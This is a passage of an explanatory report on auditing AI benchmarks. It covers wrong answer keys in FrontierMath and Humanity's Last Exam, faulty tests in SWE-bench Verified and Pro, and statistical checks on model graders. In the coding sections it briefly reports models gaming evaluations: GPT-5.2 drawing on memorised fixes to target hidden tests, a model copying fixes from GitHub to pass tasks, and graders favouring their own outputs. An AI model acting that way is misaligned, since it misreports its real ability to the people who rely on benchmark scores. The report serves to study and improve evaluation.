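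The same effect appears in text questions. *From Small to Large* audited medical questions and found faults in 65 of the 107 that all twelve tested models had missed, again 61%, but in only 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed with one another. Of those 60, 39 were ambiguous, 15 had another answer as good as the key, four had a wrong key, and two were out of date. When strong models all miss a question, the key is often wrong, but when they disagree with one another, the question is more often ambiguous than wrongly keyed.

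### Judging suspects and publishing a new version

Someone who knows an item is suspect may expect to find an error in it. The medical audit avoided this by shuffling the suspect items with 60 questions that all the models had solved. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, could not see which group a question came from or how the models had answered it. As with disputed labels, people who judge suspect items should answer them before seeing the key.

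A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined every flag and agreed with 125 of the 136. This agreement is weaker evidence if the reviewer is a similar model, because telling a model to argue the other side may have little effect. In one experiment from *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate reversed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing the model retrieved evidence against its answer reversed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. A reviewer therefore needs something to check answers against, such as a clinical guideline or an independent calculation. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the medical audit's flags.

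Model judges can also miss errors. In the audit of ImageNet-A, two vision–language models found wrong labels on 4% of the images, while a person labelling the same benchmark blind found them on 10%. People miss errors too. The same annotator put the share of wrong labels in the parts of ImageNet-Hard that came from other collections at 41%, and Guo raised the figure to 57% after allowing for the annotator's known misses. Other auditors can make this correction by deliberately planting errors in the key. If a judge catches 14 of 20 planted errors and finds 35 real ones, this suggests that there are about 50 real errors in total, provided the planted errors are no easier to spot than the real ones.

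Auditors then have to decide what to do with each broken item. If only the key is wrong, they can correct it and regrade the models' saved outputs. If they change the question's wording, the models have to answer again. They have to remove items that nobody can repair. Each revised benchmark needs a new version number and a list of changes, because scores on the old and new versions are no longer directly comparable. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench need the same steps, but auditors also have to check their tests.

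### The FrontierMath audit

An audit of FrontierMath produced results far from earlier estimates. The benchmark, run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that specialists wrote and vetted. It originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns the result, often a single whole number.

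Early human reviews suggested that FrontierMath's answer key was mostly sound. Systems-analysis.ru describes a second review of 35 problems that found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports an early estimate that about one problem in 20 needed correction. On 11 May 2026, however, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

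The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems and dropped five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and dropped seven in Tier 4.

| | Original | Corrected | Removed | In version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 problems that were corrected or removed make up 42% of the original 350. Part of the gap between 42% and one in 20 comes from what is counted as an error. Two wrong answers in 35 problems is 6% (95% interval about 2% to 19%). Adding the six problems with missing assumptions raises this to 23% (about 12% to 39%). The audit's 42% is still a little above that range, so the early reviewers probably also missed some faults. Following an author's solution is much easier than solving such a problem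 from scratch, but a reader who follows it can accept the same unstated assumption as the author.

Readers can also miss errors in published problems. FrontierMath's first public example, on Artin's primitive root conjecture, contained a formula that made no sense. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader reported finding the error and said that apparently nobody had told the authors before. The problem's author confirmed the mistake in a reply, and Epoch AI corrected it.

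The corrections raised all scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged, according to Digital Applied. Claude Fable 5 led the corrected Tier 4 with 88%. If correct answers had been marked wrong on all 19 faulty problems in the original Tier 4, a perfect model could have scored only 31 out of 50, or 62%. The real maximum was probably higher, because a model can often guess what a badly worded problem meant. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4 and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Every key in that tier had therefore matched at least one model's answer. For answers that are hard to guess, this is good evidence that few wrong keys remain.

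How well a model's matching answer supports the key depends partly on who has seen the problems. OpenAI, which makes GPT-6 Astra, funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to a subset of it, so it can study content that its competitors can't. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained a model on the problems, but a match from another company's model is a more convincing independent check of the key. Outside mathematicians can't repeat the audit because Epoch AI has made only 12 problems public. Keeping the rest private protects them from contamination, but it means relying on Epoch AI and the reviewers it chooses to find the errors. A confidential review by mathematicians with no ties to either organisation would reduce that dependence.

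### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 experts. Its makers also used a failure screen, keeping questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Guo's evidence from images suggests that the questions kept will have a higher share of wrong keys than the original pool. Three audits have found many wrong keys in HLE, but the error rates they report differ widely.

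In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole benchmark. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models made eight attempts at every question. Reviewers at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, then combined the evidence. They kept 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and another expert chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are in an "uncertain" set, each with a note on the kind of specialist who might settle it.

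Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), a team led by physicists, needed reliable questions for the experiment on checking models' reasoning in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They started with 228 HLE questions in physics and neighbouring fields such as biophysics. They kept text-only questions that had exact answers and didn't test recall, which left 99. The HLE answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of these (16%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 25%).

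Ambiguous questions change that figure considerably. The team dropped 11 of the 90 questions intended for the main experiment because they were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue needed a value for the maximum number of load cycles. HLE's answer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard. The team also corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions it kept. In total, 25 of the 90 questions (28%) were faulty.

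| Audit | Questions | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | about 29% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 in physics | Answer wrong or unphysical | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 90 of those 99 | Answer corrected or question dropped | 28% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Revised or still uncertain | 73% |

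The highest figure comes from HLE-Verified, which used a different standard of proof. FutureHouse and the physicists counted a question as faulty when they had evidence against it. HLE-Verified included a question among its 668 only if experts could confirm it, and any serious ambiguity was enough to exclude it. Some of the 689 uncertain questions may have correct answers that the available experts couldn't confirm, so 668 should not be read as the total number of correct answers in HLE.

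The change in model scores gives a rough estimate of how many questions had faults that affected results. In Zhai and colleagues' test of eight models, average scores rose after the revision by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If nearly all the improvement came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the total. That is close to the 28% and 29% from the other audits, though the subjects differ and the agreement may be partly luck.

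The higher scores are not independent proof that the new answers are correct. Models helped identify the suspect questions and suggest repairs, so the revised key could agree with models more often even where both are wrong. New experts could test this by solving a random sample of the revised questions without seeing either version of the key.

### Errors that stay hidden

All the screens described so far look for items on which models' answers don't match the key. They can find correct answers that the benchmark marked wrong, but they are much worse at finding wrong answers that it marked right, because those answers match the key.

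Suppose a model scores 850 on a benchmark of 1,000 items with 60 wrong keys. It lost a point on 40 of these by giving the right answer, and gained a point on the other 20 by giving the same wrong answer as the key. An auditor who checks only the 150 failures finds the 40 lost points and raises the score to 89%. The correct score is $850 + 40 - 20 = 870$, or 87%, so the partial audit turns a score that was two percentage points too low into one that is two too high.

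An audit that checks only the items a model failed can only raise the model's score, because it misses any points the model gained from wrong keys. The score increases after the audits of FrontierMath and HLE don't show that wrong keys only ever lower scores. Although both audits covered more than failed items, auditors who rely on models to find errors will tend to miss wrong answers in the key that the models also give.

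Contamination makes such errors more likely, since a model that has memorised a wrong key will repeat it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* treats matches with faulty keys as possible evidence of memorisation, although a common misconception could also produce them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports a clearer case. One reward model, which rates other models' replies, agreed with 78% of the labels that the screen had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its developers had trained it on a very large mixture of public preference data, which may have included material from the benchmarks.

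The medical audit also checked 60 questions that all twelve models had solved and found no fault with any of them. With a sample that small, the true fault rate among such questions could still be as high as 5%. The auditor was also a language model, so it may have missed wrong keys by making the same errors as the twelve models.

The random sample from the start of the audit helps here, provided that people judge all of it, not just the items that models missed. For each broken item in the sample, the auditor can record whether a given model lost a point it deserved or gained one it didn't deserve. In the example above, a sample of 300 items would contain about 12 items where the model lost a point and 6 where it gained one. These numbers are small, but they are enough to show that the score needs corrections in both directions.

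## Checking the tests that grade code

Coding benchmarks usually use software tests as both answer key and grader. To check the tests, an auditor has to think of the different programs someone could reasonably write for the task and ask whether the tests would pass the correct ones and fail the others.

### Hidden tests as labels

The best-known coding benchmarks of this kind derive from *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built its 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users of these projects report problems in posts called issues. A programmer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, often with new tests. The team started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that a project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.

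A model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two groups of tests on the patched code, and the patch must pass all of them. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

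This procedure guarantees that the tests distinguish the old code from one particular fix, but not that they will pass other correct fixes or fail incorrect ones. The programmers wrote the tests to confirm their own changes and had no reason to allow for a different function name or error message.

### Four kinds of fault

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts faulty tasks into four groups. Overly strict tests enforce details that the task leaves open. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a developer could not reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass. Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description called for one space but the hidden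 test required two.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an overly strict test in the task pylint-4551. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, comes with a program that draws diagrams of a codebase. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, although the user's issue never mentions that name. A patch that reads type hints correctly but uses a function with a different name causes an import error and fails before any test in that file runs.

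In sympy-18199, the prompt leaves out much of what the tests check. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds every $x$ that satisfies

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p,$$

meaning that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. The issue reports that the function misses the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. For $a = 17^2$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$, both sides leave a remainder of 0, so 0 belongs in the answer. But the original pull request fixed three issues with this function, and the task describes only this one. The tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

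The two tasks need different repairs. The Pylint test could check the finished diagram instead of importing a particular function. For the SymPy task, the benchmark maker could describe the two missing issues or remove the tests for them.

### SWE-bench Verified

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to remove such tasks. Ninety-three Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each. They rated how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI removed a task if any one developer gave it a 2 or higher on either scale. This rule discards some sound tasks, but it catches more faults than a majority vote would.

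The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks in all, and OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained for SWE-bench Verified. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the increase may have come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

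The review still missed faults, including the one in pylint-4551. To notice an overly strict test, a developer has to imagine a correct solution that would fail it. If that solution is hard to think of, all three developers may well miss the fault. By comparison, if each developer independently noticed a fault 60% of the time, all three would miss it only $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$ of the time.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked for remaining faults in the benchmark on behalf of Epoch AI. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

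### The audit of 138 tasks

OpenAI published a larger audit in February 2026, covering the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks were flawed. Of the 138, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests of functions missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

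The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The share for the whole benchmark could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If 5% of those were also faulty, the total would be about 100 tasks, or 20%.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, accept the audit as evidence of how tests go wrong, but not of how often they do. Tasks that o3 solved reliably are unlikely to have tests that reject most correct patches, but an audit of failed items cannot show how many of those tasks have tests that accept incorrect patches. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

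### How a model can pass an unfair test

A model can pass a test for an unstated detail by inferring the detail from the surrounding code, guessing it or remembering it. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, django-14725, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. Django, a framework for building websites, added a parameter with that name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and prepared its patch for hidden tests of the new behaviour.

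Contamination distorts scores more when a task's tests require a name that the task doesn't state. A skilled programmer who hasn't seen the original fix can pass fair tests but will probably fail these, while a weaker model that remembers the fix can pass them. The task then measures what was in a model's training data more than how well the model can program.

To find out how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a change to a rule for valid usernames when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this in the strongest cases. The experiment is good evidence that the models had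 seen some of the tasks in training, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores.

Wu and colleagues recommend separate checks for contamination, which can let a model memorise a task's solution, and for faulty tests. A task can have either problem without the other.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had designed it to avoid two problems with Verified, contamination and unfair rejections (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). They took the 731 public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, whose legal conditions may discourage companies from training on the code. They also added a list of requirements to each task and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. Such a list would have fixed pylint-4551. People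 also checked the tests for relevance.

OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. The best scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed a judgement before reading the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the overall share at about 30%.

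Given their totals, the two reviews must have disagreed on at least 49 of the 286 tasks, so they agreed on at most 83%. Cohen's kappa cannot exceed 0.51 with these totals, partly because both reviews judged most of the flagged tasks broken. The 74% agreement OpenAI reports is on the type of fault, not on whether a task was broken.

The engineers and the agents disagreed mostly about how strict to be. The engineers were readier to call a task broken, and "not broken" was never their most common label for a flagged task. The largest gap was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. This fault is probably the easiest to overlook, because it leads to a pass instead of a failure.

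Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If 10% of those were broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. Reviewing even 60 randomly chosen unflagged tasks would have given a rough idea of how many broken ones the filter had missed.

A developer that audits the tests its own models fail also has an interest in the result. Suppose models A and B each solve 400 of 500 tasks, and A's developer examines only A's 100 failures. It finds 60 broken tasks, 30 of which B had solved. Removing all 60 leaves A with 400 out of 440, or 91%, and B with 370 out of 440, or 84%. The comparison is unfair even if all 60 tasks are broken, because nobody checked the tasks that B failed and A solved. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it had helped to create SWE-bench Verified and had to retract its own advice about SWE-bench Pro. Its findings are more convincing where people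 outside the company have reached similar ones.

### Audits of every task

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro for overly strict tests, whether or not models had failed the task. They gave each task's description and tests to two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both answers were no, which was the case for 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro.

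Aggarwal and Hu first measured the method's errors on tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be fair or unfair. If the method catches a share $r$ of the unfair tasks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the fair ones, and it flags a share $q$ of a whole benchmark, then the actual share of unfair tasks is roughly

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}.$$

The method caught 97% of the unfair tasks from the original SWE-bench and 78% of those from SWE-bench Pro, and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. These rates give an estimated share of unfair tasks of about 21% for SWE-bench Verified and 42% for SWE-bench Pro. The SWE-bench Pro estimate is less certain because there were no known fair tasks from that benchmark to test the method on. Both estimates may be off because the tasks used to test the method were unusually clear cases.

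The definition is also broad enough to include tests that reject one reasonable fix even if most developers would write a different one. The 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified still solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the unfair tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed those tests but broken nothing else. This time, 61% passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through. When the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference supports the flags, though some of the 61% may contain errors that the loosened tests no longer catch.

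Dan, Da and colleagues (2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*) have since reviewed all 731 tasks in their own benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. They repaired 391 and discarded 89, for the following main reasons.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
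| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks is 66% of the benchmark, but many of the repairs only changed how the grading program ran the tests. The first three rows, which correspond roughly to OpenAI's four categories, add up to 190 tasks, or 26%. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams may not have picked the same tasks.

The review also shows that a filter can miss many tasks that need changes. Two audits had flagged 200 tasks, 43 of which needed no change. After a final check of the whole set, the team edited the instructions of another 116 tasks, most of which neither audit had flagged.

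If a test checked a reasonable but unstated behaviour, Dan and colleagues added that behaviour to the instructions rather than rewriting the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The team kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

On the remaining 642 tasks, the best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, scored 99.4%, and each task was solved by at least one system. These results are strong evidence that the tests no longer make any task impossible, but weaker evidence of programming ability, because the original fixes were public before the models were released and some tests may still accept incorrect patches.

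### Tests that accept incorrect code

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for weak tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write additional tests for the code affected by each fix. The model then wrote incorrect patches plausible enough to pass, and more tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, about 20%.

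In one task, Django has to give a password to a database program through a method that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that fail if the password is a number. A developer could object that the new test is too strict, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. When the team inspected its new tests, it found the same kind of problem in 53 of the 500 tasks, where the tests depended on details of the original fix. It corrected these tests before counting the rejected patches.

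It is often unclear whether a patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, which ran 877 passing patches alongside the original fixes and found that 260 behaved differently. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The issue often does not specify what the program should do in an unusual case. A patch that behaves correctly can also be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, as METR (2026) found for many patches that pass SWE-bench.

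Grading errors can also come from the program that reads the test results. UTBoost, another audit that Wu and colleagues review, corrected errors in how SWE-bench's grader read the test logs. These corrections changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified without any change to the tests.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for benchmarks that test agents, models that use tools over many steps. Under this checklist, a benchmark has task validity if the agents that can solve a task are exactly those with the ability it is meant to test. It has outcome validity if the grader reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded. The test in pylint-4551 violates outcome validity because it fails agents that have done what the issue asked. A task violates task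 validity if an agent can solve it by finding the original fix online.

For a coding benchmark, the checklist leads to roughly this procedure:

1. State the software versions that the agent should use, freeze the environment, and clear all leftover files before each task.
2. Keep the agent away from the answer. In one run on SWE-bench Pro, a leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. Only 237 of those successes held up after Dan and colleagues blocked the site.
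3. Run the reference fix, which should pass, and an empty patch, which should fail. Repeat the runs to find tests whose results change by chance.
4. Have people compare the tests with the task description, and measure how much of the relevant code the tests run. High coverage is not enough, since a test can run a line of code without checking its result.
5. Try several agents and read the surprising results, such as an easy task that every agent fails.
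6. Publish the known faults along with the scores.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks. Some requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, are impossible to fulfil, and the grader counted doing nothing as the right response.

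Some newer benchmarks report their own results against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. A benchmark can complete a step and still have the fault the step is meant to catch. Zhu and colleagues cite the human review behind SWE-bench Verified as an example of checking tests by hand, but that review missed dozens of faulty tasks. The blind re-implementation used for SWE-bench Pro checks more directly for overly strict tests, and the deliberately wrong patches of Yu and colleagues do the same for weak ones.

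Models can do a first check of a benchmark's tests with little human effort. In jonathanpgabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the tests of Terminal-Bench 2, which had already received about three hours of human review per task. It gave 15 tasks a low rating for coverage. The blogger judged two of these false alarms and could not assess three others. He proposed releasing small corrected versions of benchmarks, as software projects do. A benchmark maintainer replied that this is hard to keep up, partly because developers often withdraw the older models that would need retesting.

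Newly written tasks also need these checks. In response to its second audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. DeepSWE has prompts of this kind, and Artificial Analysis had already adopted it in place of SWE-bench Pro. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks had at least one requirement that the prompt did not state and that most passing models had ignored.

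## Using language models as annotators and graders

Software tests cannot grade an essay or a reply to a patient, and human graders are slow and expensive. Many benchmark makers therefore use a language model as the grader, and some also use one to label items. The model's grades and labels need the same supporting evidence as a human annotator's, but researchers often publish none. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. The sample was hand-picked, so the share across the whole field may differ.

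### Validating a model grader

Validating a grader starts with a sample of the outputs it will judge, taken from every model under test. As with human labels, the benchmark maker needs a random sample of typical outputs and a separate one with more rare cases, such as dangerous replies or unusual correct solutions. Several people, preferably at least three, then label each output independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts.

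The next step is to compare the grader's agreement with the human annotators to the annotators' agreement with one another. If the annotators are pharmacists who agree with each other at an alpha of 0.60, a grader that agrees with them at 0.58 is about as consistent with them as another pharmacist would be. The same 0.58 would be a poor result if the pharmacists agreed at 0.90.

Running the grader several times is no substitute for human labels. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen grade 996 students' answers to science questions three times each. The reliability of each model's average grade was at least 0.977, and the models' grades correlated with one another at about 0.9. But when the researchers used a fixed pass mark to convert the grades to "right" or "wrong", agreement with the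 official labels, measured by kappa, was only 0.49 to 0.59.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. The published figures imply that about 250 of the 996 answers were officially right, and that the graders made roughly these errors:

| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Share marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 77 | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 73 | 86 | 26% |
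| Qianwen | 125 | 44 | 17% |

GPT and Qianwen matched the official label about equally often, on 84.5% and 83.0% of the answers. But Qianwen rejected half of the right answers, so its labels would make the students look much weaker than they were. About 15% of GPT's labels were wrong, but its errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so it gave the correct overall share of right answers. A validation should therefore report both error rates. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends weighting them equally in a single figure, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. This figure is 0.79 for GPT and 0.72 for Qianwen.

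*Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) compared AI models' replies in Bengali and English, using a model to grade each reply against a list of required information. Before using the grader, Roy set three minimums: an alpha of 0.80 on all the required information, 90% exact agreement on the critical parts, and 100% on safety checks. On 30 test replies, the grader agreed with the human labels on only 25 of 30 safety checks because its instructions had gaps. For example, they did not define how serious a false statement had to be.

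Roy rewrote the instructions and tested them on 88 new replies, because a grader will do better on the examples used to fix its prompt. This time the grader matched the labels on 95 of 99 safety checks. A reviewer then rechecked the eight disputed replies, mixed with twelve undisputed ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The reviewer changed the labels of six replies, each time to the grader's answer, which raised agreement on safety checks to 99 of 99. As Roy acknowledges, rechecking only disputes cannot reveal a mistake that the reviewer and the grader share, so 95 of 99 is the fairer figure.

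In a final check on 60 of the study's real replies, the grader's alpha with a native speaker was 0.84 overall but 0.77 for Bengali. The grader therefore fell short of Roy's own minimum in the language the study was about, which the overall figure alone would not have shown. Only one person labelled these replies, so it is unclear whether two Bengali speakers would have agreed with each other any better.

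### The alternative annotator test

Comparing agreement figures does not establish how closely a model must agree with human annotators to be an acceptable grader. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test of whether a model can replace one of the human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

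The researcher first sets one annotator aside. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as the absent annotator. Let $p_j^{\text{model}}$ be the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as annotator $j$ does, and $p_j^{\text{person}}$ the share on which annotator $j$ matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats annotator $j$ if the data show, with statistical confidence, that

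$$p_j^{\text{model}} > p_j^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the model's labels. The researcher repeats the comparison for each annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three pharmacists and a model label 100 replies as safe or unsafe, and the test compares the model and the first pharmacist by how well each matches the other two. The model matches them better on 8 replies, the first pharmacist matches them better on 12, and 80 are ties. Ties count for both, so $p^{\text{model}} = 0.88$ and $p^{\text{person}} = 0.92$. The model passes the test against the first pharmacist with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ (p-value about 0.0003) but not with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (p-value about 0.09).

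Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The larger allowance for experts makes economic sense because their labels cost the most, but it makes the test most lenient where mistakes are likely to be most serious. In the example, the model passes at 0.2 even though it did worse than the pharmacist more often than it did better. A model that passes is good enough for its price, but it may not be good enough for a safety benchmark.

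One study tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten sets of human labels. On nine of them, at least one model passed the study's test with at least one type of prompt. Results also varied within a set. For instance, all the models that could read images passed on the colours of skin lesions but struggled with their shape. A benchmark maker with a rubric should therefore test models on each criterion separately.

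The original test requires the same people to label all the items, but crowd workers often label a few and leave. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%, again with statistical confidence. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, alpha must stay above 0.56 after the replacement, and if they have an alpha of 0.90, it must stay above 0.89.

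In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, a model passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The number rose to 95 when each model's best result from up to five prompting methods was counted, though picking the best result afterwards gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often sufficient. On one set of images with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

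The test is of little use when human annotators hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once alpha among the annotators fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass by following the majority while ignoring a smaller group of annotators with a different view. If that group's view matters, its labels need a separate test.

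Both tests measure a model against what people say. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the task is to choose between labels, the ideal model under their test always gives the annotators' majority vote. A model can therefore pass by repeating a common misconception, such as the one about the tongue, while a model that gives the correct answer may fail.

### Repeating the check when the model changes

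A validation of a grader applies to one version of a model with one prompt. Changing either can change the grader's errors, and companies withdraw old models, so a benchmark that runs for several years will need several validations. The simplest way to repeat the validation is to keep the human-labelled sample private and run each new grader on it.

Evidence about language models can go out of date quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had become much weaker, including model graders' preference for longer answers.

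Graders' preference for their own output was one of only three findings that had grown stronger. A benchmark maker can't assume that a newer grader is free of this bias, so the obvious precaution is not to have a model grade itself. When that isn't possible, the benchmark maker can compare the grader's scores with human labels to estimate how much of the preference is bias. If the grader scores its own replies 10 points higher than a rival's and people score them 8 points higher, most of the gap probably reflects a real difference in quality.

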